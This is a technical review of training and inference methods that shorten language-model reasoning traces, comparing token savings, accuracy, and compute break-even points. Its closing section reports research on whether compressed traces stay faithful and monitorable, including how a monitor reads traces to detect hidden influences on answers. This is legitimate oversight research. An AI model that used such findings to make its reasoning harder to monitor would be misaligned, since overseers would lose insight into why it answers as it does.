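A 32K limit somewhat understates the base model's relative ability, because it cuts off the base model on 213 problems in the hard set and Concise-9B on only 93. Lorup continued those traces to 80K. The base model gained 32 correct answers and Concise-9B gained 11, which left Concise-9B 25 behind out of 1,276, with an interval from 1 to 49. Competition mathematics accounts for 15 of the 25, a loss of 5.4 points. That loss is smaller than the 13 to 30 points Zavidnyi and colleagues found on AIME after training with a token cap, perhaps because Lorup kept only samples that had ended on their own.

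Voting over the shorter traces didn't make up the difference when using the same number of tokens. Concise-9B with escalation solved 611 of 679 mathematics problems and a single trace from the base model solved 610, but escalation used about 1.8 times as many tokens. The base model is the better choice for an operator who can allow very long reasoning on competition problems.

Lorup preregistered a test on the 600 SuperGPQA questions that required Concise-9B with escalation to come within 2 points of the base model with escalation, using at most 0.60 times the tokens. It narrowly failed both criteria. It got seven fewer questions right, with an interval too wide to establish equivalence, and used 0.606 times the tokens.

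### A terse model leaves little to remove

The same recipe had almost no effect on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from a different developer. It cut tokens by 1–4%, with no clear change in accuracy. Lorup attributes this to Olmo already being brief, since self-training can only choose among responses the model already writes. Before self-training, Olmo averaged 9,800 tokens on the 498-problem suite, the same as Concise-9B after self-training. Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which he developed the recipe, started at an average of 18,200 tokens, and the recipe cut its tokens by 43%.

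Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Lorup had tuned the recipe for one Qwen model before trying it on Olmo. Still, modest savings are not unusual. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the shortest correct solution to each problem, and it used only about 7% fewer tokens on MATH-500. Their stopping-only training saved 40% with the same model, so imitating short solutions left many unnecessary tokens.

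### How many queries repay the training

The number of queries that it takes to recover the tokens used in training is

N = tokens used in training / tokens saved per query

Lorup's two rounds produced 24,000 samples and 12,000 synthesis passes, or 36,000 responses in all. If every response reached the limit of about 8,200 tokens, the total would be 295 million tokens. Concise-9B saves about 4,000 tokens per query on his held-out problems, so N is at most about 74,000. The estimate of 50,000 counted only the samples.

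Most responses were probably shorter than the limit. The responses he kept averaged about 3,300 tokens, and if all 36,000 had been that short, N would be about 30,000. But these were the shortest correct responses, so the true N should lie between the two estimates.

Fine-tuning adds to this. It took about an hour per round on one Nvidia B200 processor and covered about 30 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so fine-tuning adds the equivalent of generating 90 million tokens, or about 22,000 queries. The total is between 50,000 and 100,000 queries. A service that handles 10,000 queries a day would recover that compute in five to ten days.

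*TERMINATOR* (2026), the trained stopping module from the audit, takes longer to break even. The paper estimates that the module's savings offset the collection of its training data after about 200,000 prompts, if traces average 16,000 tokens and the module saves 30% of them. That collection produced 110,799 traces, three times as many as Lorup's.

The estimate depends heavily on what the operator would have done otherwise. If a training-free rule already saved 2,000 of the 4,000 tokens at the same accuracy, training would need twice as many queries to break even. The estimate depends even more on the model. On Olmo, the recipe saved between 100 and 400 tokens per query, so the same outlay would need roughly half a million to four million queries to break even.

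## What else training changes in the reasoning

Cutting a trace short leaves the earlier text as the base model wrote it, while training can change any part of the trace. In Concise-9B, most of the change came after the answer had stopped changing. But Lorup used no length penalty, and models trained with one often save far more tokens than Concise-9B does, so their reasoning may change in other ways.

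### What word counts can show

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a self-adjusting penalty much like LACONIC's. They counted three groups of words in the model's responses to AIME problems before and after training. The last two columns show these counts divided by the mean response length.

| Words counted | Before | After | Per 1,000 tokens, before | Per 1,000 tokens, after |
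|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecking ("wait", "recheck", "think again") | 9.38 | 3.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Summing up ("so", "therefore", "thus") | 63.5 | 26 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Planning ("first", "second", "step") | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| All tokens | 16,900 | 6,200 | | |

After training, rechecking phrases fell by 61% while responses became 63% shorter, so the model used these phrases slightly more often per thousand tokens than before. Deleting 63% of each response at random would have produced almost the same count. The lower count alone therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model dropped excessive self-verification and kept what it needed.

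Counting words would be weak evidence about verification even if the phrases had disappeared faster than the text. In the pens trace, the model writes "Wait, let me check the groups" before doing the check itself, "Twelve divided by three is four, so that's £8." A model could drop the first sentence and keep the second, which would lower the count without removing any verification. It might also write "wait" before trying a new approach, when it has no answer to check yet. The count also doesn't distinguish the check that finds the third r in "raspberry" from one that repeats a settled result.

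In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion from similar counts that most of the text removed by training was repetitive backtracking. They trained two distilled models with a hard limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, much as in ThinkPrune. Their evidence is that on AIME 2024, hesitation words such as "but", "wait" and "hmm" fell by 85%, from 41.0 per response to 6.3, while the number of paragraphs fell by only 59%, from 125 to 51. But the smaller model's responses became 82% shorter in tokens and the larger model's 86%, so hesitation words again fell by about the same proportion as response length.

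The paragraph counts are more informative. If tokens fell by over 80% and paragraphs by 59%, the average paragraph became less than half as long. Cutting the base model's trace short would shorten the average paragraph this much only if the later paragraphs were much longer than the earlier ones. This suggests that training also compressed the writing throughout the trace.

Where in the trace the tokens disappeared is better evidence than vocabulary. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) measured this in *The Halt Vector* after training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a simple length penalty. On AMC problems, mean thinking length fell by 5.9%, but the median response became about 8% longer. The saving came mainly from the roughly 7% of traces in which the model became confident of the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. In those traces, the text after the model first became confident shrank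 from 6,369 tokens to 2,289. The model still typically became confident at about 1,650 tokens.

Jayabahu and Adeleke infer that a reward for the whole response can only trim the longest traces, because a single number doesn't indicate where in 5,000 tokens the model should have stopped. This argument is reasonable, but their run only weakly supports it. Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened the same model's MATH-500 responses by about 30%, so the 6% reduction in Jayabahu and Adeleke's run may reflect that particular run more than penalties in general.

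### Training on confidence alone

Hosseini and colleagues shortened responses with a training objective that never mentions length. Their method, ConfSFT, works as follows:

1. The model writes ordinary traces for a set of AIME problems.
2. At up to 32 of the points where a trace says "Wait", a program requests a trial answer and computes the model's confidence in it, using the same geometric mean as DEER.
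3. The program takes the trace up to that point and appends a sentence ending in "my confidence in the answer so far is", followed by the computed confidence as a percentage.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict that percentage. The loss ignores every other token, including the reasoning.
5. The updated model writes new traces for the next group of problems, and the process repeats.

The confidence values come from the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no answer key. At run time the model generates text normally, without a prompt for its confidence.

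These are the averages over five benchmarks, with 95% intervals for the change in accuracy:

| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 11.1% | +1.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 10.3% | −0.7 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.0 ± 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | −0.6 ± 1.1 |

The averages hide some losses on code. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B lost 1.9 points and gpt-oss-20b lost 2.9, and neither interval includes zero.

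These results allow a rough comparison with DEER, a training-free method, on Gemma4-E2B. With a threshold of 0.98, DEER saved 10.4% of tokens on average, almost the same as ConfSFT, but scored 57.6% compared with ConfSFT's 60.1%. Over half of that gap came from the two programming benchmarks, where DEER is weakest.

To find out whether the confidence labels mattered, Hosseini and colleagues kept the procedure and replaced the number that the model had to predict. These are the changes in token use on AIME 2024:

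| Number to predict | Gemma4-E2B | Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the trial answer | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| The same values, shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Share of the trace already written | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| 100% if the trial answer is right, 2% if wrong | +5.9% | −2.9% |

Shuffling the labels keeps the same set of percentages but breaks the link between each percentage and its trace. The saving disappeared with shuffled labels, which rules out the explanation that fine-tuning on unfinished traces makes a model briefer whatever the labels. The controls aren't perfect, since the shuffled Nemotron had two rounds of training and the others had four. The AIME 2024 problems were also used to choose the checkpoints for the main results.

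The most likely explanation is that the base model already had information about whether its answer had settled, but this information had little effect on when it stopped. Hosseini and colleagues found that in Nemotron's AIME traces, further reasoning barely improved accuracy on average once confidence was high. Yet the model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95. Brown and colleagues had found something similar in Qwen3-4B, whose stopping probability predicted whether a correct answer would last only after they trained it. Learning to report confidence may have made the base model's information available for deciding when to stop.

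This account needs a more direct test. If it is right, the trained Nemotron should write far fewer than 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reaches 0.95, and about as many up to that point as it did before training. The control with right-or-wrong labels is also hard to reconcile with this account, because those labels should be at least as useful for deciding when to stop, yet they saved almost no tokens. Perhaps the model needs a graded signal, or perhaps it can't predict correctness well enough to learn from the labels.

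### The mix of reasoning behaviours

Hosseini and colleagues also examined what kind of reasoning disappeared. They trained a classifier to label each sentence as one of eight activities, such as planning, carrying out a calculation, exploring or verifying, and applied it to AIME 2025 traces from before and after training. They summarise the change as

D = ½ Σ |share of activity k after − share of activity k before|

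If verification falls from 30% of the tokens to 20% and calculation rises from 40% to 50%, D is 10 percentage points.

ConfSFT changed the shares only slightly. L1-Max, ThinkPrune and On-Policy SFT changed them much more, with large shifts in calculation, exploration and verification. The classifier provides better evidence than a list of keywords because it reads each sentence with the one before it and agreed well with the reference labels on held-out sentences.

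However, the comparison partly reflects how much text each method removed. ConfSFT shortened AIME traces by 10–18%. If verification makes up 30% of a trace and a method removes 10% of the trace, all of it verification, the share of verification falls to 20/90, or 22%, so D can't exceed 8 points. L1-Max and ThinkPrune often remove more than half of the text, which allows much larger shifts. On-Policy SFT is a fairer comparison because it shortened AIME traces by a similar amount, 7–23% depending on the model, and still changed the mix substantially.

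A stable mix of activities doesn't show where the trace became shorter. The model might have shortened every part by the same proportion, or it might have stopped sooner. A model that rechecks a settled answer may start again with a new method, plan it and carry out the calculation. The slack then contains the same activities as the reasoning before it, so cutting it would leave the shares almost unchanged. Forcing answers at points along the traces, as Lorup did, could distinguish the two explanations.

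### A stopping signal trained into the weights

Jayabahu and Adeleke looked for a stopping signal in the activations of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They took 457 traces that ended in a right answer and found the point in each after which the model gave the right answer a consistently high probability. They then subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it to get what they call the halt vector. Adding this vector to the activations made the model stop sooner, and adding more of it strengthened the effect. At a moderate strength, responses were 31% shorter, but accuracy fell from 72% to 56%.

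The vector therefore controls stopping, but it doesn't tell the model when stopping is safe. As the paper acknowledges, it separates late positions in a trace from early ones, so adding it pushes the model towards whatever it normally does at the end. To supply the timing, Jayabahu and Adeleke forced answers along the traces of 24 training problems and found the earliest point at which the forced answer was right. They then trained the first 19 of the model's 28 layers to reproduce this target:

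target activation = base model's activation + s × halt vector

where s reaches its full value at the earliest correct forced answer and stays there. The later layers didn't change, so they would respond to the altered activations as before. After training, the effect no longer required any intervention at run time.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before / after | Thinking tokens before / after | Unfinished traces before / after |
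|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.4% / 93.0% | 3,101 / 2,495 | 3% / 1% |
| AMC | 81.3% / 82.2% | 6,280 / 4,760 | 11% / 2% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% / 49.2% | 10,413 / 7,898 | 31% / 6% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% / 38.5% | 10,808 / 8,376 | 38% / 9% |

Training towards a random vector of the same size did not shorten the reasoning. On 100 separate problems, the trained model cut more from traces that had more removable text, with a correlation of 0.70 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.85). So training on 24 problems was enough to connect stopping to something about the state of the reasoning, which would be surprising if the base model did not already contain such information.

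On AIME 2024, though, most of the saving may come from traces that used to run to the limit of about 16,000 tokens. A quarter of all traces didn't finish before but now do. If those traces average 7,900 tokens, like the rest, they account for about four fifths of the tokens saved. A plain token limit would shorten such traces too.

DEER also did well on this model. With a threshold of 0.98, it reduced thinking on MATH-500 by 45% without changing accuracy, while the trained model reduced it by 20%. On AMC, DEER reduced thinking by 38%, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. These tests used one response per question and always chose the most probable token. Choosing tokens this way often sent the base model into loops, which gave DEER more to remove. The paper doesn't claim to beat early exit on efficiency, and its results give little reason to prefer training for MATH-500.

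The most useful part of the study for comparing training with cutting is a set of runs on cut traces. When Jayabahu and Adeleke trained for longer on 150 problems, the saving disappeared, apparently because the loss also rewarded the model for reproducing its full-length traces. They tried to prevent this by deleting everything after the earliest correct forced answer. These are the results on the 100 separate problems:

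| Training on 150 problems | Accuracy | Change in thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.5% | |
| Full traces with the halt vector, 12 passes | 82.5% | −0.2% |
| Cut traces with the halt vector, 4 passes | 79.0% | −12.6% |
| Cut traces with the halt vector, 12 passes | 73.3% | −23.1% |
| Cut traces alone, 12 passes | 80.2% | −0.9% |

Training on cut traces alone taught the model almost nothing about stopping. In a related experiment, the tokens that mark the stop made up only 0.34% of the loss, so nearly all of the training was on text the model could already write. Combining cut traces with the halt vector shortened the output but lowered the score by up to 11 points.

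One reason may be that the earliest correct forced answer can be a lucky guess, or one the model would abandon a few lines later. A trace cut there is an example of stopping before the work is finished. Zavidnyi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on cut traces lowered accuracy, while fine-tuning on naturally short traces did not. So a cut that works at run time does not necessarily make a good training example.

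### Were the short solutions already there?

If training makes a model write short correct solutions, the base model may have been able to write them all along. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, searched for them without changing the weights. Their program develops several unfinished traces at once and repeatedly keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token:

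Φ = (1/k) Σ log p(token i | question and earlier tokens)

where k is the number of tokens so far. It stops when one of the surviving traces closes its thinking block.

On 100 MATH-500 problems, ordinary samples from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were right 84% of the time and averaged 3,419 tokens. Keeping four candidate traces, ranked by the probability of the whole trace, raised accuracy to 92% and cut the average to 2,609 tokens. Ranking candidates by the probability of the latest token alone gave even shorter traces, but accuracy fell to 79%. The useful short traces were therefore the ones that were probable from start to finish, not just the ones that ended early. With whole-trace ranking, the closing delimiter was also usually the most probable next token when it appeared.

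The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that short correct traces exist in the base model's distribution and that the model's own probabilities can help find them. This is narrower than their conclusion that models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. The eight-point gain on 100 problems is within noise if we treat the two results as independent, and the 10,000-token limit may have cut off some of the ordinary samples.

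As a substitute for training, the search uses a lot of tokens. Keeping four candidates through about 2,200 thinking tokens each takes nearly 9,000 tokens in total, compared with 3,419 for one ordinary response. With about the same number of tokens, an operator could take a vote over two ordinary responses, or draw a third to break a tie.

The search is more useful for training. In reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues replaced two of the eight samples for each question with traces from a version of the search that adds whole steps. The reward was for correctness alone. These are results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with mean tokens in brackets:

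| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% (3,871) | 51.9% (11,305) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 92.0% (3,219) | 52.5% (8,424) |
| GRPO with two searched samples | 93.0% (2,141) | 55.3% (6,422) |

Adding the searched samples to GRPO cut token use by another third on MATH-500 and a quarter on AIME compared with ordinary GRPO, without a length penalty. The searched traces were short and often correct, so rewarding correct answers also made short traces more likely. The trained models also wrote fewer steps after first reaching the correct answer.

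### The shortest correct solution

Bian and colleagues try to measure how short a correct solution can be. They sample k responses to a question and record the length of the shortest correct one, counting each wrong response as 16,384 tokens:

L_k = min(l₁, l₂, …, l_k)

L_k never rises as k grows. They define its limit as the minimal sufficient length, the fewest tokens the model needs to answer correctly. In their experiments, the average L_k fell steeply at first and then levelled off, usually below 4,096 tokens.

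The limit exists, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning a question requires. Like the oracle in the audit, it benefits from lucky guesses, so with unlimited samples it could be a few tokens. Even on AIME, with 1,000 possible answers, 512 blind guesses would include the right one 40% of the time. Few real samples are blind guesses, so L_k levels off at a higher value in practice, but that value still depends on how many samples the evaluator draws. The estimates were also lower for smaller models, which is odd if they measure necessary reasoning, since a weaker model shouldn't need less reasoning.

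The estimate is still useful as a description of what the base model can produce. Bian and colleagues compared the trained model's response lengths on AIME 2024 with the shortest correct response among 512 samples. When that shortest response was over 2,048 tokens, the trained model usually came close to its length. On other problems, the trained model wrote more than the shortest correct response, because the reward gave no extra credit for responses under 2,048 tokens.

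After training, lengths that had been extremely rare in the base model's correct responses were normal. The larger model's average AIME response fell from 10,689 tokens to 1,531, and its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 49.6%. On MATH-500, its average response fell from 3,682 tokens to 712, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.4%. Sampling until a short response appears is not an alternative to this kind of training, and Muennighoff and colleagues found it impractical.

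### Making solutions likelier or creating new ones

Two responses of the same length may use different reasoning, so matching lengths don't prove that the trained model reproduces solutions the base model could already write. Pass@k can help to separate the possibilities. Suppose the base model writes a short correct solution to some question in 2% of its samples and the trained model does so in 60%. With one sample each, the difference is enormous. With 128 samples, the base model finds at least one such solution

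1 − 0.98¹²⁸ = 92%

of the time, and the gap nearly closes. If the base model could never write one, the gap would remain however many samples it drew.

Sampling cannot show that a probability is exactly zero. If 512 samples contain no short correct solution, its probability could still be as high as 0.6%. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the current model samples, but after hundreds of small updates, the model may sample solutions that it would almost never have produced at the start. The distinction between making a solution more likely and producing a new one is therefore partly a matter of degree, and any claim about it should state the number of samples, k.

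The available results favour the explanation that training makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. ConfSFT changed average pass@8 by at most half a point on any of the four models. However, Hosseini and colleagues report the same pass@8 and pass@1 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, which looks like an error. Lorup's pass@4 results were also nearly unchanged. On AIME 2025, Arora and Zanette's penalty raised Nemotron's pass@8 from 67.1% to 71.6% but lowered Gemma's from 56.9% to 53.5%, while On-Policy SFT lowered Gemma's to 45.5%. Because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, only the drop under On-Policy SFT is large enough to suggest that training made some solutions harder to reach.

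Ordinary pass@k also ignores response length, so a base model that solves a question in 15,000 tokens gets the same credit as a trained model that solves it in 2,000. To test whether the short solutions are new, an evaluator should count a sample as successful only if it is correct and below a chosen length, then compare the two models as k grows. The 512 samples that Bian and colleagues drew for each question would be enough for a first attempt.

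### Whether a shorter trace still explains the answer

People also read traces to find out why a model gave an answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether shorter traces make this harder. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think on competition mathematics with three rewards: ThinkPrune's, L1's, and one that compares each response's length with the shortest and longest in its group. They tested L1 at three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and reward setting.

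They measured faithfulness by how well a trace helps someone to predict the model's other answers. For example, a reasoning model reads a patient's record and says whether the patient has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, once without seeing the trace and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

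If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, which gives a score of 30%. The three base models scored between 29.8% and 38.4%.

Training lowered the score significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo's traces by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But the group-relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the same model's traces by 42% without lowering the score. Shorter traces can evidently contain as much useful information as longer ones.

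Most of the loss in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. When a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make its answers predictable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found that where faithfulness fell, consistency had usually fallen too. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in trace length.

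Olmo's diabetes predictions show how this happens. The base model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1, at a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but this factor no longer determined the answer. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks would not reveal this change.

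Monitorability is a narrower property, and training reduced it less. To measure it, the researchers add something to the question that might sway the model, such as evidence of the user's political views or a statement that most colleagues favour a particular wrong diagnosis. Another model reads only the trace and judges whether the addition influenced the answer. The trained models mentioned such influences about as often as their base models did, probably because a mention takes only one sentence. Monitorability fell in some cases of very heavy compression. The size of the drop depended on how much shorter the traces were than the base model's, so one model could have longer traces than another and still be harder to monitor.

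Cutting a trace short can cause similar problems. The program may stop the model before it mentions the influence, and Mo and colleagues found that answers forced early are often unstable. But the text before the cut is what the base model would have written anyway, so tests of the base model's traces still apply to it. After training, the developer has to test the whole trace again and check whether the answers are consistent on tasks not used in training.
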